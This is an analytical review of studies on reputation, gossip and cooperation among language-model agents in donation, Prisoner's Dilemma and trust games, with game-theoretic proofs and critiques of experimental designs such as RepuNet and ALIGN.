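# Reputation and trust among language-model agents: what the simulations show and where they fail to generalise

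## Reputation, trust and the games used to study them

A person's reputation is what others believe about them based on their past conduct, and it is one of the main reasons strangers help each other. In the past few years, researchers have begun to study whether reputation also leads agents built from large language models to help each other. They place the agents in simple games where helping means giving something up, tell them how the others have behaved, and count how often they help.

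In a sample prompt from Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, agent 2_4 holds 74 units of an unspecified resource and its partner for the round, agent 1_3, holds 56. The prompt lists earlier donations: 1_3 gave 60% of its units to 1_2 in round 3, 1_2 gave half of its units to 1_10 in round 2, and 1_10 gave half to 1_11 in round 1. Agent 1_3 will receive double whatever 2_4 gives up. The prompt ends with a question about how many units to give, and the model replies with a few lines of reasoning and a number.

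The experimenters arrange the pairings so that 2_4 and 1_3 never meet again, which means 1_3 can't repay anything 2_4 gives it. If 2_4 cares only about its own total, it has reason to donate only if another agent might later see the donation in its prompt and give 2_4 more because of it. Whether language models act on that possibility, and whether it is why they give, are open questions.

### How a language model becomes a player

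A large language model is a program that continues text. On its own, it has no name, no stake in a game and no memory of earlier calls. Experimenters add these with ordinary code around the model. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, describe the standard arrangement as three modules: a profile that sets the agent's role and preferences, a memory that stores what has happened to it, and an action module that turns the model's reply into a move.

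The prompts published in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) show how the parts of a simulation fit together. One block of text sets out the rules and describes the agent as "self-interested, far-sighted, rational". A second block, rewritten for each decision, adds the agent's name, its partner's name, what each of them holds and a log of the agent's own earlier rounds. The model must answer in a fixed format, with a short justification and the word "cooperate" or "defect". The program reads that word, moves the points, adds the outcome to the log and assembles the next prompt. The agent's memory is therefore text that the program puts back into the prompt, and the experimenter decides how much of it to include.

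A single model can play every agent, because only the text it is given distinguishes one agent from another. Ren and colleagues ran their main experiments with twenty agents on one model, GPT-4o mini. One profile describes Liam O'Connor, 53, from Ireland, as "rational and self-interested", and another describes Aisha Ibrahim, 41, from Nigeria, as "altruistic and cooperative". Vallinder and Hughes start with twelve agents whose instructions are identical apart from a label such as 1_2. Each agent comes up with a slightly different strategy only because the model picks its words with some randomness.

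Twelve copies of a model are less independent than twelve people because they share the same training and the resulting habits. If the model tends to be generous, the whole population will be too. Statistically, a run with twelve agents is closer to one observation than to twelve.

### Reciprocity, reputation and gossip

In these games, an agent cooperates when it gives up points to benefit another player. It defects when it keeps its points instead, even if it has betrayed no one.

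Direct reciprocity means helping someone because they have helped you or may do so later. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they treated others, when third parties will judge you in the same way. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reduces it to two steps, in which A sees B help C and then A helps B. Experimenters who want to study indirect reciprocity alone must rule out direct reciprocity, usually by ensuring that no pair meets twice. Vallinder and Hughes do this, and so do Zhu and colleagues. Ren and colleagues let agents keep links with partners they like, so some of the cooperation in their populations may be direct reciprocity.

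The simplest form of reputation is the image score, which goes up by one each time a player helps and down by one each time it refuses. Many theoretical models use only two values, good and bad. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses such a model with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and cooperate only with players who have a good reputation. A good reputation benefits a player only if enough others use the third strategy, since the other two treat everyone alike. In RepuNet, the system that Ren and colleagues built, a reputation consists of a sentence or two and a number from −1 to 1.

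Whatever the form, a population needs two rules, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* treats as separate parts of a social norm. An action rule prescribes how to treat a player with a given reputation, and an assessment rule prescribes how a player's reputation changes after it acts. The assessment rule is the difficult one. Suppose B refuses to help C, who is known for refusing to help others. Under image scoring B loses a point, and others may then refuse to help B, even though B only refused a free-rider. Other norms allow for justified defection, meaning that refusing someone with a bad reputation does not count against the refuser. That seems fairer, but it takes more information, because an observer has to know whom B refused and how that person had behaved. This is why the chain in 2_4's prompt runs back past 1_3 to 1_2 and 1_10. Vallinder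 and Hughes chose it as the least information with which a norm of justified punishment could still emerge. People often seem to use image scoring, the cruder rule. Milinski describes an experiment with a planted player who never gave anything, in which those who refused to help this player were penalised almost as often as image scoring predicts.

Gossip is a message from one agent to others about a third agent's conduct. The sender chooses what to pass on and may lie, unlike a supplied history, which is a true record that the experimenter writes into the prompt. Listeners do not always allow for this. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, 309 people in the Netherlands logged 5,284 pieces of gossip over ten days, and receivers overwhelmingly believed what they heard and revised their opinion of the target.

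### The donation game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game

In the donation game, a donor chooses whether to give up c points so that a recipient gains a larger number, b. The recipient makes no choice. Zhu and colleagues set c = 1 and b = 5. Players alternate between the roles. If everyone gives, each player loses 1 point and gains 5 over two rounds, an average of 2 points a round. A lone player who never gives, while the others give regardless, averages 2.5. If nobody gives, everyone gets zero. Vallinder and Hughes use a looser version, in which the donor can give up any amount and the recipient receives twice as much.

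In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players move at once. Ren and colleagues use the textbook payoffs: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player always earns more by defecting (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects), but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because it earns the pair 5 per round instead of 6.

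The donation game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if both players act as donors to each other at the same time, as the payoff matrix in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* shows.

| Own move | Partner's move | Two-way donation game (b = 5, c = 1) | Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 1, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 0 |
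| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 1 |

The two games differ slightly, though. In the donation game, a player always scores 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting. With the payoffs that Ren and colleagues use, the difference is 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the temptation to defect is greater when the partner can be trusted to cooperate.

The trust game adds an order of play. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in a 1995 experiment, which EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises. Investor and trustee each start with $10. The investor sends x dollars, the experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee decides how much, y, to send back. In the notation of *Aging and wisdom*, the investor finishes with 10 − x + y and the trustee with 10 + 3x − y. If the investor sends $5 and gets $7.50 back,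 the investor ends up with $12.50 and the trustee with $17.50. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. Each then finishes with $10, although sending the full $10 would have given them $40 to share. In the original experiment, however, 30 of the 32 investors sent money to anonymous strangers who had no reputation to protect.

Experimenters adapt these rules freely. In Ren and colleagues' version, the trustee first proposes a division, which the investor accepts or declines. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee then keeps the agreement or breaks it. Zhu and colleagues stay closer to the original game but let each player publicly assess the other afterwards.

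Trust here means accepting a risk of loss that depends on how someone else behaves, and a reputation helps in deciding whether to take that risk. In the trust game, an investor uses a trustee's record to predict what will happen to the investor's own money. The recipient in the donation game makes no decision, so the donor can't be using the record that way. A donor that gives more to a recipient with a good reputation is either responding to how that recipient treated others or considering how its own choice will look later. "The agent used reputation" can therefore describe quite different behaviour in the two games.

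### What a simulation might establish

When agents help each other in one of these games, a researcher might conclude any of three things, and they need very different evidence.

**Models can use reputational information.** A researcher can test this by holding the prompt fixed, changing the partner's record and seeing whether the donation changes. Milinski recounts a comparable study with Swiss students, in eight groups of ten, who could pay 2 francs to give another student 4. In all but one group, the students who received money had better image scores, on average, than those who did not. The ability to use reputation implies little about how much agents will cooperate, because an agent that helps only one partner in ten is still using reputation well if it picks the right one.

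Showing that reputation raises cooperation requires comparing two populations that are alike except for the reputation system. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, point out that most experiments on gossip compare it with having no reputational information, which makes it impossible to tell whether gossip itself helped or any source of reputation would have. Even a well-controlled comparison would not establish the agents' motives, because cooperation could rise when kind agents find out whom to be kind to.

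**Reputation can give self-interested agents a reason to cooperate, but agents may also help for other reasons.** When A helps B, who has a good reputation, A may be rewarding B or trying to improve its own reputation. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) separated these motives in people. Subjects played 80 periods of a donation game in which helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15, and only half of them had a score visible to others at any time. When the recipient's score was visible, donors whose own score was also visible helped 74% of the time. Donors with hidden scores had nothing to gain from helping but still did so 37% of the time, and more often when the recipient had a better record. When both scores were hidden, donors helped 32% of the time. If everyone's score had been public,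 the experiment would have shown only the high rate of helping, and its designers could easily have attributed all of it to concern for reputation.

The claim about self-interest needs the strictest design of the three. The agents must value only their own payoff, which rules out a population containing some that would help anyway. A good reputation must earn an agent more than it costs to build. And cooperation must fall when the experimenter removes only the link between conduct and later income. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with language models. Their self-interest usually comes from an instruction in the prompt, which they may follow loosely. A model trained on human writing may also give simply because texts that mention donors and reputations tend to go on to describe generosity.

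Most of the evidence on language models comes from three studies. Vallinder and Hughes give copies of one model true records of others' donations, and let the highest earners in each generation pass their strategies on to newcomers. Ren and colleagues have agents form opinions of one another, gossip and choose their partners, in a population where ten of the twenty profiles are altruistic. Zhu and colleagues instruct every agent in their system, ALIGN, to be self-interested. Only the two agents involved see each donation, and the recipient can report on it to the others.

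Zhu and colleagues present ALIGN partly as a correction to the other two, objecting that Ren and colleagues seed the population with altruists and that Vallinder and Hughes rely on centralised access to other agents' conduct. The first objection is much more serious for the claim about self-interest, because an agent with an altruistic profile needs no selfish reason to be generous. Centralised access matters less, since a true record from the experimenter can give a selfish agent as good a reason to be generous as gossip can.

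## Working out what self-interested agents should do

To judge whether agents cooperated out of self-interest, we first need to know whether cooperating was in their interest. In the donation game, that depends mainly on whether the agents know when the game will end and on who learns what a donor did. Zhu and colleagues offer proofs of four propositions that cover the main combinations of these conditions. Three of the proofs are correct, though one needs a qualification about group size. The fourth, which concerns gossip, has a gap, but changing the strategies closes it.

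The test is subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone after any history of play, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed the strategies. Those histories matter for threats. For example, agents might follow a strategy of refusing to deal with anyone who has cheated. If nobody cheats, they never have to carry out the threat, but it should deter a would-be cheat only if they would be willing to.

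### A known last round

If b = 5, c = 1 and everyone knows the game will last ten rounds, a donor in round 10 loses 1 point by helping and has no later round in which to earn it back, so it refuses. A donor in round 9 gains nothing from a good record, because donors in round 10 will refuse everybody regardless of their records, so it refuses too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It gives the same answer for a thousand rounds as for ten, even if every agent can see every past action.

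Universal defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the finite game, and Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes for using games of this kind. The criticism has merit, but backward induction assumes that each agent is selfish and also expects the others to be selfish and to follow the reasoning through. If a donor in round 9 thinks that helping will raise its chance of receiving 5 points in round 10 by more than 20 percentage points, helping is the selfish choice. An agent built on a generous model and playing against copies of itself might reasonably think so. Cooperation in a finite game shows that some agents either don't reason selfishly, as the theory assumes, or doubt that the others do.

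### An endless game without witnesses

Suppose instead that play continues indefinitely, so there is no last round to reason back from. Only the recipient sees what the donor does, and the two never meet again, so no future partner will know whether the donor helped. The donor loses 1 point by helping and its later payoffs don't change, so refusing is better in every round. Zhu and colleagues conclude that universal defection is again the only equilibrium.

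Their proof assumes that other agents act only on public information, but agents can also act on their own experience. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience. This can work through a chain of retaliation in which a cheated agent refuses its next partner, that partner refuses someone else, and eventually somebody refuses the original cheat. In a small group, this may happen soon enough to deter cheating.

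An endless game in which no two agents meet twice needs an endless supply of strangers. Twelve agents, for example, run out of new partners after eleven rounds. In a population large enough for such a game, refusals would almost never get back to the agent who started them, so Zhu and colleagues' conclusion holds. It does not carry over to a small group whose members meet repeatedly.

Chains of retaliation are fragile. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study randomly matched players, some of whom may be types that never cooperate. They prove that cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups, under a technical assumption about how many such players there are. Even when players can recognise one another, cooperation fails if the group is large relative to the players' patience.

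### What a public record is worth

When everyone can see every action, Zhu and colleagues' proof uses a strategy called grim trigger, in which an agent helps until anyone refuses and then never helps again. After a refusal, no agent has a reason to help, since nobody else will. Before that, a donor has to compare the points it would receive over time if it helps with those it would receive if it refuses.

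If it refuses, it gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. If it helps, it pays c now, receives b in the next round as a recipient, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now, so the stream is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

Each pair of rounds is worth γb − c when it begins, and each pair counts for γ² times as much as the pair before it. For any γ below 1, the total is

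(γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

This is zero or more exactly when γ is at least c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. We can interpret γ as the probability that the game continues for another round, which gives the expected lengths in the table.

| γ | Expected length of the game in rounds | Value of cooperating | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198.5 | 0 |

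At γ = 0.1, no other strategy could sustain cooperation. Even if the other agents rewarded a single act of help by helping the donor every time it was later a recipient, without requiring any more help from it, that reward would be worth about half a point, and the donor would have given up 1 point to earn it.

At γ = 0.99, cooperation is highly rewarding, but only if the other agents respond to the record. If every other donor refuses regardless of record, a good record brings no benefit and refusing is the best choice at any γ. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the endless game, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, report that always defecting is likewise stable under every social norm in public goods games, where players contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared equally.

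Many outcomes are possible between universal help and universal refusal. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, proves that patient, randomly matched agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome through a self-enforcing norm. So for an endless game with public records and a high γ, the theory rules out hardly any level of cooperation. It is consistent with self-interested agents helping each other 90% of the time or never.

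The theory's only sharp predictions are that self-interested agents will refuse to help when the last round is known, when a large population has no records, or when γ is 0.1. These conditions are therefore the most informative tests of self-interest. An agent that helps in them has some other reason to help, has miscalculated, or expects the others to depart from the theory. High cooperation with records and a high γ is, on its own, much weaker evidence of self-interest, because generous agents would also cooperate.

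### Image scoring and the cost of refusing

An equilibrium describes what an agent should do if the others already follow their equilibrium strategies, but not how they might come to follow them. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) studied that question with an evolutionary model in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each of 100 simulated players starts with an image score of 0 and inherits a threshold, and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. Players who earn more leave more offspring with the same threshold, so successful thresholds can spread without the players calculating anything.

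With b = 1, c = 0.1 and an average of 2.5 interactions per player in each generation, players with a threshold of 0 had displaced all the others after 166 generations. They help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as refused. No player in the simulation cared about others, and direct reciprocity was practically impossible because the same two players almost never met again.

Players need to know each other's scores for this to work. In a simplified version with two scores, good and bad, Nowak and Sigmund derive the condition qb > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. With b = 5 and c = 1, donors must know the score more than one time in five. The average number of rounds must also exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c), which is 1.5 if donors always know the score and 5 if q is 0.3.

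The ratio c/b sets the threshold for both q and γ because both shrink the reward for helping. The reward is discounted by γ because it comes later, and by q because it depends on the next donor knowing what happened. If donors help strangers by default and an agent with a bad record loses only its next donation, then an agent that refuses to help loses γqb in expected help. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if γqb is at least c, so at γ = 0.5 donors need to know the record at least 40% of the time.

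Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups when news travels slowly. In simulations where about ten players saw each act, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

Even with full information, cooperation in the model keeps collapsing. Once nearly everyone is cooperating, players who check scores and players who help unconditionally earn the same, so the unconditional helpers can spread by chance. When there are enough unconditional helpers, defectors can exploit them and take over. Later the score-checkers drive out the defectors, and the cycle starts again. When Nowak and Sigmund removed the unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer. This suggests that agents that are too kind can make cooperation less stable in a population of language-model agents.

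Image scoring also penalises players for punishing others, since refusing to help even a known defector lowers a player's own score, as Nowak and Sigmund themselves point out. Helping reduces a selfish donor's payoff by c and improves the donor's score by the same amount whoever the recipient is. If helping a good recipient is worthwhile, then helping a bad one is just as worthwhile, so the donor has no reason to look at the recipient's score. But a good score is valuable only because donors do look at scores. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who considered only their own score, fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

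The problem can stay hidden if nobody makes mistakes, because a population of helpers contains no bad scores and nobody has to punish anyone. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd added errors to the model, so that players sometimes end up with a bad record by accident. They found that image scoring could no longer support indirect reciprocity, but a strategy based on standing could. Under that strategy, a player keeps its good standing when it refuses to help someone in bad standing.

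### Norms that excuse justified defection

In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked every possible norm in a model with two reputations. Each norm pairs an assessment rule with an action rule. An assessment rule assigns the donor a new reputation for each combination of its old reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. With eight cases and two possible verdicts in each, there are 256 assessment rules. An action rule covers four cases, which makes 16 rules. Of the 4,096 pairs, only eight proved crucial to sustaining cooperation, and researchers now call them the leading eight.

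All eight norms treat helping a good person as good and refusing a good person as bad. They also treat a good donor's refusal to help a bad person as good, whereas image scoring penalises this justified defection. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) added in a follow-up, *The leading eight*, that a successful norm must let people recover a good reputation, so a donor with a bad reputation should help a good recipient and become good again by doing so.

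The table compares a two-valued version of image scoring with two of the leading eight norms, using the rules set out in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023). Under both leading-eight norms, donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

| What the donor does | New reputation under image scoring | Under Simple Standing | Under Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
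| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple Standing differs from image scoring only in the last row, but that change gives a selfish donor a reason to treat recipients differently. To keep a good reputation, the donor has to help good recipients but not bad ones. Stern Judging also gives donors a bad reputation for helping defectors.

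Murase and Hilbe report that the leading eight are stable if b is greater than c and errors are rare. Their condition is easier to meet than γ ≥ c/b because their players interact so often that delay doesn't matter. They also assume that everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else, which is a strong assumption for agents that form their own impressions from a log of messages.

Observers need more information to apply these norms than to keep image scores. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) argue in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* that image scoring fails to provide robust incentives and that standing depends too heavily on information. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), they show that if a player's record can reflect what both partners did, an equilibrium can support any action that leaves players strictly better off than they could guarantee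 themselves. Equilibria can support fewer actions if the record reflects only what the player did.

It's also unclear whether people judge each other in the way the theory requires. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) described everyday situations to participants, who rated justified defection as neither good nor bad. A model that learned its moral judgements from human writing might well do the same.

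Under the norms that work best in group games, a player in good standing helps if all the others are in good standing and stops helping if even one is not. When Wei and colleagues gave language models more social information, the models' judgements shifted towards punishing by refusing to help, but the models did not follow the full rule.

### A gap in the proof for gossip

Zhu and colleagues' fourth proposition is that cooperation can still be an equilibrium when γ is at least c/b and other agents learn of a donor's action only from the recipient's report, as in ALIGN. In their proof, they propose two rules. Donors help any recipient who has never been reported for defecting, and never again help anyone who has. Recipients always report truthfully.

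The proof covers a donor with a clean record who expects to meet recipients with clean records. Helping is then worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), as before. But the proof omits the case where a donor with a clean record meets a reported defector. The rules require this donor to refuse. The defector then truthfully reports the refusal, and because the rules make no exception for refusals they require, every later donor refuses this donor too. From then on, the most it can earn is 0. If it breaks the rules and helps the defector, it loses 1 point, receives a good report and continues to be helped, which is worth about 198.5 at γ = 0.99.

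A selfish donor would therefore help the defector, so the stated strategies are not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This also undermines the deterrent, because an agent thinking about cheating can work out that the next donor will help it anyway to avoid ruining its own reputation. Image scoring has the same weakness, but the problem is worse here because a single refusal ruins an agent's reputation permanently.

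The proof also contains a smaller mistake. It sets a reported defector's future return to 0 whatever that agent does. The rule for donors depends only on the recipient's record, so a reported defector must still help recipients with clean records. At γ = 0.99, a defector that followed the rule would lose about 50 points in total and get nothing in return, so it would do better to refuse.

The grim trigger from the public-record case doesn't solve the problem. Under that strategy, a single reported refusal ends cooperation for everyone, including the recipient who reports it. A cheated recipient therefore earns nothing more if it tells the truth, but keeps future earnings worth about 196.5 points if it claims that the donor helped. It would lie, and donors who foresee this can cheat safely.

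Simple Standing does repair the proof. Suppose that a donor gets a bad mark only for refusing a recipient in good standing, and that each new turn as donor replaces the old mark. Recipients need only report what the donor did, because everyone can look up the recipient's own standing in the same public log. A donor then faces one of two situations:

- **The recipient is in good standing.** Helping costs c and secures a donation worth γb in the next round. Refusing saves c and loses that donation. Helping is at least as good whenever γ is at least c/b.
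- **The recipient has a bad mark.** Refusing saves c and leaves the donor in good standing, so it will still receive help in the next round. If everyone else is in good standing, refusing is worth about 199.5 at γ = 0.99, which is 1 point more than helping.

The donor's own mark doesn't affect either comparison, and its next turn as donor wipes out the effect of this one, so the two cases cover every possible history, including those in which half the population has misbehaved. Permanent marks would fail in those histories even if the norm excused justified defection. Agents with a permanent bad mark have no reason to help anyone, so if nearly everyone had one, a donor in good standing would have little chance of recovering what it gave.

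Zhu and colleagues are right that gossip can support cooperation among selfish agents at the threshold they give, but the agents need a more forgiving norm than the one in the proof. The punishment is then much milder than in the proof. An agent that refuses a good recipient saves 1 point and loses a donation worth 4.95, but it can regain its good reputation on its next turn.

The repair still gives recipients no positive reason to tell the truth. A recipient's future income depends on what others report about it, and its own report affects only a donor it will never meet again, so it earns the same whether it lies or tells the truth. Formally that is enough for an equilibrium, since nobody gains by deviating, but if writing an accurate report took even a little effort, a selfish recipient wouldn't bother. And if recipients' reports no longer reflected what donors did, donors would have no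 reason to help.

The experiments with ALIGN depend on recipients who report defectors more or less accurately. When agents told to care only about their own payoff do this, the payoff can't explain it. They may wrongly believe that honesty will increase their payoff, or they may have learned to complain honestly in training. The prompt may also encourage it, since recipients are asked to consider whether the donor is trustworthy and how "to avoid being exploited", although this donor will never have another chance to exploit them.

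## Giving agents their motives: populations seeded with altruists

Ren and colleagues found that nearly all their agents ended up cooperating when they could form reputations, and hardly any did when they couldn't. Zhu and colleagues correctly object that half of those agents had altruistic profiles, but the altruists explain less of the result than Zhu and colleagues imply. A bigger problem for the claim about reputation is that most of the effect remains when the agents don't tell each other about third parties.

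### One encounter in RepuNet

Suppose agent A defects against agent B in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The program then calls the language model several times to work out how B reacts.

In the first call, the model reads B's memory of the encounter and any previous opinion B had of A, then writes a new reputation for A. The prompt specifies three traits to judge: trustworthiness, "pro-sociality" and competence. The model writes a short description and divides a total weight of 1 among five grades, from very bad to very good. B also writes a reputation for itself, based on the same three traits, its own profile and its conduct in the encounter. A does the same, so each encounter produces four reputations.

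Next, B decides whether to deal with A again. RepuNet records this decision as a one-way link from B to A, which B can cut after any later encounter.

B may then gossip by picking a listener, C, from its own records and telling C what A did. C summarises the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account B's reputation and how much earlier gossip C found hard to believe. C then revises its opinion of A and can cut any link it has to A, but it can't form a link with an agent it has never met.

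The model makes all these judgements in response to prompts, without any formula. A has a separate reputation with each agent that has an opinion of it, stored in that agent's own database, and no official reputation.

### Cooperation with and without reputations

Ren and colleagues ran three scenarios five times each, with twenty agents on GPT-4o mini. The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, adapted from a human field experiment, residents of a hot region decide whether to join a voluntary programme to reduce energy use. The residents talk for 200 rounds and can change their decision every five rounds. The third is the investment version of the trust game, which lasts 100 rounds. Agents start with 10 units and get a new role, investor or trustee, each round. Investors meet trustees at random half the time and choose them by reputation the other half.

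In the comparison condition, agents keep their profiles, memories and network links, but they don't write reputations or gossip. Of two further conditions, one removes only gossip and the other only reputations. The table gives averages over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation | Energy programme: participation | Investment: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
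| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is much too large to be due to chance. In the energy scenario, for example, the reported spread is only 3 percentage points with RepuNet and 6 without it.

The third row is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues write that rates fell below 20% when they removed either reputations or the whole of RepuNet, but their table gives 46%, 29% and 26% for the populations without reputations. Results in the investment game also varied widely, with a reported spread of 34 points around the 26%. If that is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run must have ended with a success rate above 60%. It seems that some populations can keep cooperating without written reputations.

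Ren and colleagues also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma on Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which helps to check whether the result is peculiar to GPT-4o mini. They didn't run the other two scenarios on those models, and every run on every model included the altruists.

### Why gossip makes so little difference

Removing gossip lowered the rates by 2 to 4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Ren and colleagues conclude that direct encounters matter more than gossip. This is awkward for a study of reputation because, if agents keep their opinions to themselves, an agent without gossip knows only how its partner has treated it, not how the partner has treated anyone else. It can practise direct reciprocity and choose its partners, but it has almost no basis for indirect reciprocity.

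The agents in the bottom row had the same kind of first-hand experience stored in their memories, and they could also keep or cut links. But they cooperated 9% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against 90% for agents that wrote reputations but didn't gossip. Neither group heard reports about third parties. The difference is that in the second group, the model had to write an assessment of each partner, and of the agent itself, after every encounter.

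Writing an assessment might help an agent use what it already knows, because a current score is easier to act on than a long log of past rounds. An agent with a score for each partner might therefore be better at rewarding the ones that treated it well and dropping the others. That would be a real effect of keeping records, but it would work through direct reciprocity.

The prompts might also suggest good behaviour. After each encounter, even a selfish agent has to assess its own honesty and its "inclination to help and cooperate with others". Ren and colleagues included these self-reputations partly to help agents "maintain appropriate behaviors". A model that has just described itself as reliable and cooperative may cooperate because that fits the description. A person might do the same, but cooperating for that reason wouldn't show that either expected to benefit from a good reputation.

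The condition without reputations can't separate these explanations because it removes both the assessments of partners and the self-assessments. Removing only the self-assessments would help. Another test could keep every step but have the agents rate themselves and one another on something irrelevant to the game, such as their sense of humour. If cooperation stayed near 90% in that version, reputation for cooperative conduct could hardly be the cause.

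Ren and colleagues found that in the energy and investment scenarios, agents that cooperated more had better reputations (p < 0.002). They take this as further evidence that agents care about reputation, and infer a feedback loop in which agents cooperate to protect their standing. But the agents were prompted to count pro-sociality as part of a good reputation, so the correlation would appear even if no agent cared what the others thought of it.

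### What ten altruists can explain

The profiles suggest how agents should behave as well as assigning them a motive. In the investment game, the ten selfish agents are all described as tending to choose strategies that "maximize your personal interests", and their profiles differ only in details such as name, age and nationality. The altruists have individual descriptions, many of which mention trust or fairness. Mateo Garcia, for instance, is to "prioritize fairness, trust, and mutual benefit in every transaction", which comes close to an instruction to keep agreements.

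The profiles in the energy scenario go further. The selfish residents are "reluctant to participate in initiatives that require sacrifices", while Mateo, an altruist, will put up with the heat "to help conserve energy during peak usage periods". Some of the altruists' descriptions even mention the programme whose uptake the experiment measures. When these agents sign up, they are following their profiles, so the selfish agents' decisions are the informative ones.

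However, altruistic profiles didn't produce much cooperation by themselves. The populations without RepuNet contained the same ten altruists, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still ended at 9%. If all agents played equally often, the altruists were cooperating at most 18% of the time by then. In the energy scenario, 19% participation is about four of the twenty agents, so at least six of the ten altruists were staying out of the programme. Agents with altruistic profiles evidently don't cooperate unconditionally. They may start by cooperating and stop after meeting enough defectors, which would fit the earlier studies Ren and colleagues cite, in which language models often defected permanently after one betrayal.

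The altruists can't account for all the cooperation with RepuNet either. Even if they always cooperated, the selfish half would have to cooperate 86% of the time for the whole population to reach 93%, again assuming that everyone played equally often. That assumption may fail, because RepuNet lets agents avoid partners they dislike. If selfish agents made only a quarter of the moves, they would need to cooperate 72% of the time, and if they made only a tenth, 30% would be enough. Cooperation could therefore look high partly because defectors had stopped playing.

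The energy scenario avoids this problem because its participation rate includes every resident, however isolated. Participation of 85% means seventeen agents out of twenty, so at least seven selfish ones signed up despite their profiles. It's hard to see what they gained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good reputation can bring an agent cooperative partners and so more points, but in the energy scenario, as Ren and colleagues describe it, reputation mainly affects who will talk to the agent. The selfish residents may simply have been persuaded by their neighbours, many of whom had public-spirited profiles.

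So reputations, or at least the prompts that produce them, changed what the selfish agents did. The altruists may still have been necessary to get cooperation started. In a population of twenty selfish agents, the early rounds might consist mostly of defection. Agents would then give each other bad reputations and cut their links, and a newly cooperative agent would find few partners willing to reward it. With ten altruists, some agents earn good reputations almost at once, and the others can see whom they would benefit from treating well. In the energy scenario, the agents' gossip was mostly praise, and the example Ren and colleagues give is a message about the "remarkable" view of the programme held by Isabella, one of the ten altruists.

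If the altruists mattered only at the start, the result would still mean that selfish agents join in once cooperation is under way, though they may not begin it. To check this, we would want to see cooperation over time for each kind of profile separately. Ren and colleagues report only averages for the whole population, and their pictures of the network colour agents by reputation, not by profile. In the run they show for the investment game, all twenty agents finish with good reputations in a single cluster, which suggests that the selfish agents came to cooperate, at least in that run.

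### Seeding in reinforcement learning

Researchers had used seeded populations before anyone built them from language models. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) studies ten agents that begin with no knowledge of the game and learn from their payoffs. Each agent keeps a table estimating how well cooperating and defecting work in each situation, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Randomly paired agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each sees whether its partner's reputation is 0 or 1. A central observer assigns the reputations using Stern Judging, one of the "leading eight" norms.

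Stern Judging can sustain cooperation in theory, but the agents rarely learned to cooperate. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, they did little better under Stern Judging than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation whatever they did. Evolutionary models of the same situation had predicted around 70% cooperation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the agents reached only about 40%.

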